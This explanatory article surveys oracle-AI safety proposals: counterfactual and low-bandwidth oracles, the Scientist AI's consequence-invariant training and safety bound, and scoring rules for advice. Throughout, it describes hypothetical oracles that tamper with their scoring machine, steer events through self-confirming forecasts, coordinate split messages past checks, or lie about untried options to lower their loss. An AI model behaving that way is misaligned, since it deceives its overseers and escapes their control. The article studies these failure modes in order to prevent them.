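Two counterfactual oracles can restore the self-confirming forecasts that the design was meant to remove. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its own forecast but people still see the other's. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, each oracle should therefore forecast 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. Both conditions hold only when each oracle forecasts 10.5. At the bank, both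 oracles could settle on 0.99, and each would be right about what happens when its own answer goes unread.

One remedy is for different groups to share the random device, so that it hides all their oracles' answers at the same time. Competitors would have to cooperate, and the remedy fails if somebody rephrases the question. Rubi and Johannes expect people to do this, because they will want an answer to every question they ask. Answers to related questions then leak information about the hidden forecast, and the training data come from a world that the oracle has influenced.

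A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper* proposed letting people ask again, but having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that every answer would then describe an extremely unlikely world. With ε at one in a hundred, three erasures in a row have a probability of one in a million, and by then the frustrated users might be behaving very oddly. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again. Rarer erasures frustrate fewer users, but they also give the oracle fewer training examples, so it learns more slowly.

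### Scoring an answer after an erasure

A machine must still score the forecasts that nobody reads, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that this machine can't be manipulated. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the researcher Alex Turner objected that any scoring system is a physical device in the same world as the oracle. Making it hard to hack is the same kind of problem as confining the oracle.

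The post's author replied that the device could be extremely simple. A computer could store the forecast, obtain the true figure from people who have not seen the forecast, and subtract one from the other. This leaves far less to exploit than a judge who reads the answer and forms an opinion. But by the end of the discussion the author was less confident. An oracle that tries to match the true figure and one that tries to lower the difference stored in the computer's memory behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper. Whether training would produce either kind of oracle is a separate question. The post also raises the possibility that a hostile government or AI system will gain control of the scoring before the outcome is known. An oracle that foresaw this might give the answer that the future controller would reward.

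The scoring machine also needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. Flu admissions can be counted every spring, but for many other questions someone has to produce the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The health agency could ask how many admissions would follow from vaccinating schoolchildren first, but it would have to commit to vaccinating them first whenever an erasure happened, without having seen the forecast. Few agencies would keep that commitment if the plan were to close every school for a month. An oracle that expected the agency to break it would have no incentive to work out what the closure would do.

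### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list, L, that its designers draw up. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that might do serious harm and permit only shorter ones. People read every answer, with no erasures, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards.

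Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies, from which the oracle must pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes in at rank r, the reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The designers don't have to write down a formula, however. They can reward whatever answer they later find most useful, and leave a sufficiently capable oracle to work out what that will be.

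Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't limit the effects those answers can have. A trusted oracle could ruin the bank just by saying "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome does not depend on whether people know the answer, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving". For these questions, the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent still scores best when people hear the oracle's answer.

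Suppose three shares would rise by 5%, 3% and 2% if the oracle said nothing, and that naming a share adds one percentage point to its rise. If the oracle names the second share, it rises by 4%, still less than the first share's 5%. The oracle earns the full reward only by naming the share that would have won anyway, so the question is top answer preserving. If naming a share adds four points instead, the second share would rise by 7% if named and the third by 6%, and either would beat the first. Every answer then earns the full reward, so the oracle's answer decides which share wins, and the reward doesn't determine which one it names.

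Armstrong and O'Rourke called it crucial that the low-bandwidth oracle's reward end with each answer. Splitting one answer between two oracles brings back the danger this rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Five bits distinguish 32 possibilities, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The designers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They would then have checked 32 messages for each half, but none of the 1,024 combinations. If one list contains 32 verbs and the other the names of 32 banks, every entry is harmless on its own, but "abandon" followed by the name of a bank could start a run on that bank.

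Armstrong and O'Rourke allow such a division only if the designers can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second. Neither oracle then gains from the combined effect of the two halves. If nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second arrives, people read the combined message before either reward is set. Each oracle could then supply part of a message that raises both rewards.

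### What people could ask

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either design. His announcement, *Contest*, required each entry to state how long an episode would last and how someone would calculate the outcome before the episode ended. That excluded some of the most tempting suggestions, such as asking why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations or which forms of faster-than-light travel are possible. The oracle could choose from a short list of answers to either question, but nobody would know by the end of the episode whether to reward it.

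According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict work that people would otherwise have done themselves. Wei Dai, who won the prize for that oracle, proposed asking it for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum in some future period. If the prediction was erased unread, people would write their posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the prediction resembled the most popular ones. When a prediction was shown, readers would see only the kind of posts they would have written anyway, but sooner. Wei Dai recognised that a prediction could exploit flaws in how the program measures resemblance.

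He also proposed having the oracle predict future newspapers so that people could prepare for disasters. He noted that the oracle would have no incentive to predict a disaster severe enough to destroy the scoring system, because that prediction would never be scored. The lack of a warning might then reassure people even though such a disaster was coming.

Wei Dai and William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai's entry asked the oracle where police should look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress, with a reward that depended on what they found. This fits the recommended type of question well, because naming a location does not put evidence there. The entry describes the result as a minimally intrusive police state, which is an objection to this use of the oracle, not to the reward. William_S suggested having the oracle choose, from a list, the most useful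 line of criticism of a plan for building safe AI. In this case the answer could affect the result, since people may think harder about a criticism they know the oracle recommended.

The largest of the smaller prizes went to a contributor called cousin_it for finding a flaw. He had suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the message that its users would send back to themselves after a week without its answer. But during that week the users might consult another oracle that looked a further week ahead, and include its answer in their message. A chain of such predictions could carry text back from years in the future. If a hostile AI system existed by then, its messages could reach the present even if every oracle predicted honestly. The discussion produced a partial remedy, which is that after an erasure, nobody consults any oracle for the period the forecast covers, such as a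 week for a one-week forecast. This prevents long chains, but a hostile system that arose within the week could still write the message.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, won a prize for proposing that the oracle help produce its own training examples. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's reward would depend on how closely its hidden answer matched the person's. One commenter pointed out that the oracle could reply to every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that argument. The person would repeat it, the two answers would match, and the oracle would earn a perfect score. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when the answers to all the smaller questions were also erased, but people would then have to answer them all by hand, and their number grows exponentially with each level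 of subdivision.

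## Training a predictor without feedback from the effects of its answers

A counterfactual oracle learns slowly because it can be rewarded only for hidden answers. Developers can avoid this delay by training a predictor on records that already exist and never rewarding or selecting it for what happens after people use its answers. The answers may still change the world, but those changes don't affect its training.

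The most developed plan of this kind is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio leads, is building it. The team's 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives a formal safety argument for the system's predictor.

### From "X" to "someone said X"

Language models first learn by imitating human text. People often write to persuade, please or get what they want, and Bengio fears that a model picks up these aims too. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, adds that a model trained on text as if it were fact will repeat whatever claims the text contains. If people filled the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, the model would repeat that claim.

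The Scientist AI's developers therefore begin by rewriting the data, a step they call contextualisation. A program turns each claim into a record of who made it, where and when. For example, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that this claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs enter the data as plain facts.

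The predictor must then estimate whether the claims are true. Whenever a source says X, training makes the predictor assign a probability to "X is true" as one possible explanation for the statement. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, such as the source's financial interests.

Suppose one winter in four is severe, and a newspaper announces in October that this winter will be. If the newspaper runs such a story before 80% of severe winters and 30% of mild ones, the probability of a severe winter given the story is

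(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 0.47.

A model that imitated the newspaper would announce a severe winter, whereas the Scientist AI should answer 0.47.

This answer is a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a set of initial probabilities, called the prior, on the data. The Scientist AI's prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Developers train the network to reduce a loss that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. In practice no network will reach zero, because the exact calculation is far too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and do not depend on their own effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

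The developers fix the dataset before training begins. After release, they might learn that a flu forecast came true or that the health agency acted on it, but they must not use either fact in the current round of training. They also must not choose which saved version of the network to keep based on how well each version's forecasts did in use.

### Choosing which answer to publish

The predictor still has to predict the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues would train it on questions such as "how likely is this bank to fail if the system publishes a forecast of q?" Each value of q makes a separate question with one correct answer. If depositors panic at any forecast of 0.5 or higher, the correct answer might be 0.99 for those values of q and 0.02 for lower ones. Training doesn't reward the predictor for causing a bank run, because the predictor doesn't choose q and the loss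 doesn't depend on which forecast people eventually see.

Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, makes the choice. It searches for a self-confirming forecast, and if there are several, it must choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect. The rule may be to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here means publishing 0.02.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different rule, picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means the forecast further from certainty, it also selects 0.02 at this bank. But if calm depositors cut the risk of failure to 0.005, then 0.99 is the less certain forecast, and the rule selects it and causes a run, because it ignores the consequences of the forecast.

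The scaffold also applies a guardrail before releasing an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of some specified harm if people receive the answer and if they don't, then compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose publishing a flu plan would raise the probability of a dangerous drug shortage from 0.001 to 0.003. The log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the plan. This approach assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding is also risky, such as a warning of a severe winter, need a separate analysis.

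All this requires the predictor to know how people react to its forecasts before it has published any. The 2026 paper suggests adding to the data small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such what-if questions accurately as an open problem.

### What "consequence-invariant" means

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor based on the effects its answers would have. It may still penalise the predictor for misjudging those effects. For example, wrongly predicting that depositors will stay calm increases the loss, but frightening them does not.

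Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine a list of every way the world could go. A consequence shuffle, σ, swaps possible futures with one another while leaving the past alone and preserving the prior probability of every event. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y in context x. Swapping the futures in the question must leave the answer unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′. Suppose training favoured one of two equally accurate predictors because it led to a preferred future. Swapping the two futures should then reverse the preference, but an invariant process would have to keep it the same.

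The posterior satisfies this definition, but a randomly initialized network almost certainly doesn't, because its errors are not symmetrical. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, not to the network at every stage of training.

The paper illustrates the definition with a number, z, that moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that z will go up. The true probability then equals the published one, except that it never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Any forecast between these limits is therefore self-confirming.

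An oracle could use this freedom to steer z. Suppose z starts at 0 and the oracle favours 10. It publishes a forecast of 3/4 whenever z is below 10 and 1/4 whenever z is above. On average, z climbs half a unit per step, reaches 10 after 20 steps and then stays nearby. Every forecast is correct, so checking the oracle's accuracy would not detect the steering.

Consequence invariance rules this oracle out. Consider the shuffle that swaps up with down, so that position 5 becomes position −5. The paper's prior treats the two directions alike, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

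Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

At z = 0, this requires a forecast of 1/2, but the steering oracle publishes 3/4. At z = 5 and z = −5, the forecasts must add up to 1, but the oracle publishes 3/4 at both. A predictor that satisfied the equation could push z towards 10 when z is positive only if it pushed z equally strongly towards −10 when z is negative.

However, an oracle that favours 0 passes the test, because publishing 1/4 above zero and 3/4 below satisfies the equation. The mirror symmetry does not stop an oracle from steering towards a target that is its own mirror image, such as 0. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and the starting point is random. Any position can then be swapped for any other, so an invariant predictor must publish the same forecast everywhere and cannot favour a position.

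How much the definition protects therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this critical but do not analyse it. Real outcomes are rarely as symmetric as up and down. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, differ in probability and in many of their effects, so no shuffle simply exchanges them. Bengio and colleagues also call invariant training a strong requirement that is difficult to check from outside, and they leave the exact relationship between their plain-language rule and the mathematical one for future work.

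### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached a loss of zero, the predictor would equal the posterior. Real training stops earlier, and the imperfect network it produces might be dangerous. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that the network is dangerous at every step of training.

Designers first specify a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit they have set. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

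P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

All possible untrained networks, each with its own random settings, can be sorted into bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

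The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

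The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper presents this figure only as an illustration. But without independence, the fraction could be vastly larger. A neural network produces all its answers with the same weights, so one blind spot about, say, slow emotional manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the networks in a band had this blind spot, R_shell would be at least 0.01. With a C_bad of 100, the bound would be 1, which wouldn't rule anything out.

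An appendix supports the claim of rarity with geometry. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions, 10,000 of which are critical for safety. Treat its errors as an arrow in a space of a million dimensions that is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on the critical questions. If danger requires 2%, the dangerous fraction is at most

exp(−500,000 × [0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99)]),

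which is about 10^−850. But if predictors typically put 2% of their squared error on the critical questions, the formula gives 1. This could easily happen, since data on unprecedented harms are scarce. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which should help, and concede that the bound weakens if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

The other factor, C_bad, is also an assumption. The theorem requires only that some finite C_bad exists, but the bound is useful only if C_bad is small compared with 1/R_shell. Suppose R_shell were 10^−20,000 but one training run in ten still produced a dangerous predictor. C_bad would then be at least 10^19,999, and the bound would be true but useless. The authors expect a much smaller value because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental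 link between danger and something training responds to, such as the slope of the loss.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio called the resulting chance of harm astronomically small and said adding noise during training helps secure the guarantee. The paper is more cautious and lists the effect of noise on C_bad as a question for theory and experiment.

The overall safety case also needs the guardrail to work when the predictor is perfect. Bengio and colleagues state this condition separately and say that designers must check or assume it for each use. A guardrail that checks answers one at a time might not meet it. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, a guardrail that blocked only increases above 0.5 would let them all through. If the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000 and turning a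 one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk.

Even if every assumption holds, the bound covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, lists three exclusions:

- **Honest mistakes.** An oracle might badly underestimate a new flu strain because its data contain nothing similar. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a hazard that the data do not reveal doesn't count.
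- **Misuse.** Someone could ask an honest predictor for help with an attack.
- **Agents built on top.** A program could ask the predictor how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve some goal, then carry out the best one.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent might learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. He hopes to prevent this by training the agent and the guardrail as a single network, but the published theorem doesn't cover that design. It also doesn't cover several predictors that affect one another, which matters because two counterfactual oracles can bring back the bank run that each was meant to avoid.

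### Would a very good predictor pursue goals anyway?

Some people doubt that removing feedback is enough, because they expect any sufficiently good predictor to pursue goals. Their argument runs as follows.

1. To answer hard questions on many subjects, a predictor needs general abilities. It has to decide which inputs deserve attention, which calculations to run and when to stop.
2. Training strengthens whichever of these internal decisions make the answers more accurate. The predictor therefore already selects means to an end.
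3. A more capable predictor has more means available, such as influencing its readers or taking over more computing power.
4. The natural way to extend its habits is to use the new means for the same end.
5. Training on past data offers no opportunity to influence anything, so a predictor with this tendency gives the same answers as one without it, and training cannot remove the tendency.
6. So a capable predictor may start to steer the world once people use it, although training never rewarded it for steering.

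The first three steps are fairly plausible, although deciding which paragraph to read closely is very different from planning to seize a data centre. The fourth step is the crux. Choosing calculations that improve an answer doesn't require representing the outside world as something to change. A chess program searches millions of positions, but its search doesn't include ways to distract its opponent. Defenders of the argument reply that a general predictor, unlike a chess program, has a model of the outside world that includes itself. They offer the fourth step as a reasonable default assumption, not something they can prove.

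One objection to the fifth step is that a network would have to be an imperfect schemer before it became a perfect one, because gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes to a network that already partly works. An imperfect schemer would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and distort its answer to influence someone. On past data, this only makes the answer less accurate, so training would weaken the tendency to distort answers.

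The argument may also prove too much. A network that predicted well in training and then showed every real user a picture of a paperclip would also score perfectly. Nobody expects training to produce that network, so a schemer's perfect training score is no reason to expect a schemer either. Defenders answer that planning, unlike showing paperclips, is useful for prediction. They add that a network might acquire the idea of steering only once it was clever enough not to make mistakes. This is possible, but it requires the network to learn both to plan and to hide its planning, when a network that just answered the question would score equally well.

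Rubi and Johannes show why high accuracy in training isn't enough to establish how a predictor will behave once its answers can affect events. They describe several policies that do equally well on past data, where the answers affect nothing, but behave differently once people read the answers.

| What the network may have learned to do | What happens once people read its answers |
|---|---|
| Report its estimated probabilities | It has no preference between self-confirming forecasts |
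| Maximise its expected score on the current question | It picks the self-confirming forecast with the most predictable outcome |
| Maximise its total accuracy over all questions | It steers people towards asking many easy questions |
| Minimise its total error over all questions | It steers people away from asking questions |
| Make its earlier forecasts correct in hindsight | It uses later opportunities to bring them about |

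Rubi and Johannes think that training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler than maximising the score. An honest reporter and a score-maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to work out what to report, and this extra step doesn't improve its score on past data.

They are less hopeful about their safest case, a "consequence-blind" oracle that ignores any effect of its answers. They consider it unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. Myopia, meaning that the oracle cares only about the current question, might arise by default, but nothing in training on past data pushes towards it. Myopia also may not be enough to make the oracle safe. If a network treated its own choice as evidence of how copies of itself would choose, it might give a slightly worse answer to make other copies' questions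 easier, because this would mean that they were doing the same for it.

The 2026 paper addresses part of this. Its loss covers questions about the effects of publishing a forecast, and only the posterior scores perfectly on all questions, so the policies in the table would have different losses on some questions. But developers can train on only a finite sample of questions, and a network might recognise that a question mentioning next month's news comes from a real user. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous network would need a coordinated pattern of errors on safety questions, and that such patterns are rare among networks with the same loss. They also expect the Explainer's written reasoning to expose many hidden goals, but concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words.

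The rarity claim restates the same dispute. If accurate predictors usually pursue goals, then the dangerous fraction is large in the low-loss bands, and so R_shell is large. The theorem shows how safety depends on whether accurate predictors usually pursue goals, but it doesn't establish whether they do. At present, the gradient-descent objection is a better reason than the theorem to doubt hidden goals, because it identifies a training pressure against them. That pressure is strongest against clumsy scheming and does little once a network can reliably tell real questions from training ones.

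### Retraining on a world that earlier answers shaped

The argument so far covers a single round of training. A flu oracle whose data end last spring will soon be out of date, so the agency will want to retrain it. The 2026 paper allows events that follow a release to enter a larger dataset for the next round as ordinary records, provided that neither round rewards a predictor for causing them.

Under this rule the predictor earns no reward for influencing events, but its forecasts can still influence them. If a forecast starts a bank run, the next predictor is trained on data that includes the run. The Scientist AI has some protection, because its data can also record that the system published a 0.99 probability of failure before the depositors panicked. The next predictor can then attribute the failure to the forecast instead of to the bank's finances.

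This protection fails if the records no longer show where a claim came from. Suppose the oracle forecasts a severe winter and ten newspapers repeat the forecast without naming the source. Ten independent stories of the kind described earlier would raise the probability of a severe winter from 0.25 to 0.9998, but ten copies of one forecast provide no more evidence than the original. A new predictor that treated the copies as independent reports would assign a probability close to 1 to a severe winter that the old predictor had rated only as likely.

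Retraining can also bring back selection for influence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated learning systems that could improve their later performance by changing the data they would meet, much as a recommender system can change its users' tastes. Adding an outer layer of training that adjusted how a system learned could lead it to exploit this. They reduced the problem by moving learners between environments, so that a learner did not benefit from the changes it had caused.

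A company could create such an outer layer without programming one. Suppose it sells forecasts about banks, drops designs whose forecasts do badly in use, and keeps developing the rest. Where the alarming forecast has the lower loss, as at the first bank, the company would eventually keep the design whose forecasts cause runs, even though each round of training was consequence-invariant.

Bengio and colleagues forbid selection by results within a training run, and assume that the prior and the data for each run are neutral. Feedback could still enter through a company's choice of its next design, so the ban would have to cover that choice too. Companies would find this hard to obey, because customers judge a forecaster by its record. As a compromise, they could compare designs only on events that no published forecast could have affected, such as tomorrow's temperature.

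### Tests, cost and timing

The 2026 paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. One compares answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what a source said or what is true. Another searches for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would not establish the claim, because a search can miss rare cases. Experiments have already shown that language models trained on past events can make useful forecasts, but they measured accuracy and did not test for hidden goals.

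LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and to adapt existing language models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that adapting an existing model would lose the mathematical guarantee, because the proof assumes that training starts from a random network. He said it might still show that deception falls without a loss of ability. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development.

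Money is one obstacle. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant, while the leading AI companies together spend hundreds of billions. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for an ordinary model of the same size, because only the data format and the loss change. Using a Scientist AI to monitor another company's agent would still roughly double the computing bill if the monitor had to be as capable as the agent, although one that specialised in predicting harm might need less computing. These estimates leave open the cost of rewriting a dataset the size of the internet, or of generating explanations for the claims in it.

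*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, argues that a system that can't act will fall behind systems that explore, and that it can never learn what causes what, because correlations alone cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. The second claim is too strong, because a predictor can learn from other people's interventions, such as the thousands of randomised trials in medical records. The first claim has some merit. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that if two theories fit all past data equally well, their system will average between them and not seek an experiment to tell them apart, so someone else must run it. Bengio suggests that the predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative, but a system that then carried it out would be an agent, which the theorem does not cover.

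The critique also points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it. The guardrail could withhold such an answer if it predicted enough harm. Otherwise, the user would have a plan for building the kind of system that the Scientist AI was meant to replace.

Timing may be the more serious practical problem. Bengio expects a convincing demonstration to take another year or two of engineering, and a full-sized agent to require more money than LawZero has. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, argued for working on existing systems instead. If patching their worst faults cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, he said, that would achieve four times as much as a perfect method that later removed the remaining 10%. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that an early, imperfect predictor could serve as an extra monitor for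 existing agents. This monitor would lack the guarantee, but it might be less likely to share an agent's faults because it would have been trained differently.

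## Rewarding advice when only the chosen option is tried

Before choosing between flu campaigns, the health agency could ask the oracle how each one would turn out. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such conditional forecasts also address the danger of a published forecast influencing people, as in the bank run example, because each one already specifies how people respond. But the agency can run only one campaign, so it never learns whether the oracle was right about the others.

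### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose the agency wants to keep flu admissions below 15,000 and can afford one of two campaigns. Option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The agency picks whichever option the oracle rates higher, waits until spring, and scores the forecast for that option with the quadratic loss.

If the oracle is honest, the agency chooses A, and the oracle's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Now suppose the oracle reports 0.05 for A and stays honest about B. The agency chooses B, which will probably fail, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The oracle has cut its loss by more than half by steering the agency away from the better campaign. Because the agency never runs A, nobody finds out that the 0.05 forecast was wrong.

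The lie increases the oracle's reward because B's result is easier to predict. If A succeeded with probability 0.95, honesty would give a loss of 0.0475, and the oracle would gain nothing by steering the agency towards B. The reward therefore discourages the oracle from recommending promising but uncertain options, which are often the ones an agency most needs advice about.

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm drew attention to this problem in 2010 and proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve it for a single forecaster if the asker always takes the option that the forecasts favour. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. An asymmetric rule can solve the problem, but it requires the designers to say which outcomes they want.

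Markets have a similar weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the asker takes the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all trades on the rest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses one to choose between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the forecast for solar, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. If the trader also claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company invests in solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader can expect to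 earn 2/9 of a point for having corrected the solar forecast.

### Trying every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the asker choose at random, with some chance of taking every option, and divide the score by the probability of the option it took. Let φ(A) and φ(B) be the probabilities of choosing each campaign, and L(A) and L(B) the ordinary expected losses on the two forecasts. The oracle's expected loss is then

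φ(A) × L(A)/φ(A) + φ(B) × L(B)/φ(B) = L(A) + L(B).

The probabilities cancel, so the oracle's expected loss is the same as if the agency had tried both campaigns, and it gains nothing by influencing the choice. Honest reporting now has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for A adds 0.55² = 0.3025 for the error, which brings the total to 0.6325.

Chen and colleagues compare the asker to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they think the assistant is unlikely to mark. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, a student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

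The drawback is that the agency must sometimes take the worse option. If it follows the forecasts 99% of the time, its chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.595. That is a small loss when B is merely useless, but the list of options might include something catastrophic. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen, since traders have no reason to be accurate about an option that the asker will never try. With a single forecaster, the exceptions to this requirement are too rare to be useful.

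They concede that a promise to act on such a draw may not be credible. If the oracle expects the agency to back out whenever the draw picks a disastrous option, it can safely lie about that option. The agency could leave disastrous options off the list, but it may have been relying on the oracle to identify them.

Dividing by small probabilities also makes the scores very noisy. Suppose the oracle lies about A, so that the agency tries A only once in a hundred decisions. If A then succeeds, dividing by 0.01 turns the loss of 0.9025 into 90.25. In the other 99 decisions, the oracle receives no penalty for the lie. An agency that runs one campaign a year would wait about a century to test A, and making the random choices rarer would lengthen the wait. Hudson similarly objects that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

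The method is better suited to low-stakes decisions that people make often, such as which reminder to text to each patient. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated repeated choices in which each agent had only part of the relevant information. The agents learned to solve the problem when they were rewarded with strictly proper scores for decisions.

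### Running a random option beside the recommended one

Some askers can try two options at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding a random research project alongside the oracle's pick and rewarding the oracle with the value of its pick minus the value of the random project. Suppose three projects would be worth 10, 6 and 2. If the oracle picks the best one, a random choice between the other two is worth 4 on average, so the expected reward is 6. The expected reward is 0 for picking the middle project and −6 for picking the worst.

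If the oracle's reward were just the value of its pick, it would also do best by picking the top project. Comparing the pick with another project makes its value easier to judge. It is hard to say whether a project that produced three decent papers was a good choice, but people can compare it with another that had the same money over the same years. Subtracting one result from the other also removes luck that both projects shared, such as a boom in their field.

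Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the funders' assessment to be entirely subjective. Funders who know which project the oracle picked may judge it more kindly, so assessors who don't know which one it picked would be safer. But even these assessors could not correct for good researchers joining a project because the oracle had picked it.

The same arrangement could make conditional forecasts honest without giving up the best option. The funders always run the project with the best forecast, and every other project has a known chance of being the comparison, so they can divide each score by the probability of running that project, as Chen and colleagues do. But this works only for options that can run side by side without affecting each other. An agency can't both close every school and keep them all open, although it could close the schools in a few districts. The random project also costs money,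 and running a better one beside it doesn't undo any harm it causes.

### Rewarding only the recommendation

An agency that trusts its oracle may not need a forecast for every option. It could ask for a single recommendation and follow it.

Sometimes an asker can score a recommendation without following it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) analyses the case where the advice doesn't affect the facts that determine which action was best. Suppose the oracle recommends how much road salt a hospital should buy. After the winter, the hospital knows how much ice there was and can work out what each quantity would have been worth, however much it bought. An oracle scored on that value does best by recommending the quantity with the highest expected value. The method fails for flu campaigns, because the campaign affects the number of admissions and the agency sees only the result of the one it ran.

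In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to reward an oracle when the asker always follows its recommendation. The oracle recommends an option and predicts its outcome, and its reward depends on the prediction and the actual outcome. They call a reward rule proper if the oracle can do no better than to recommend the option with the highest expected value for the asker and predict its outcome honestly.

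They first show that, apart from edge cases, a proper rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and what its expected value is. It can't strictly reward honesty about how likely a particular outcome is or how much the results might vary. If the asker sees some private evidence before deciding, the rule can also reward an honest forecast of that evidence.

Suppose the best campaign could end in any of ten equally likely ways, while another campaign is certain to fail. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest prediction scores 0.1 on average for the best campaign and 1 for the failing one. Rewarding accuracy about the details would therefore encourage the oracle to recommend the campaign that is certain to fail. The limit makes no difference when the only outcomes are success and failure, because the expected value then determines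 the whole forecast.

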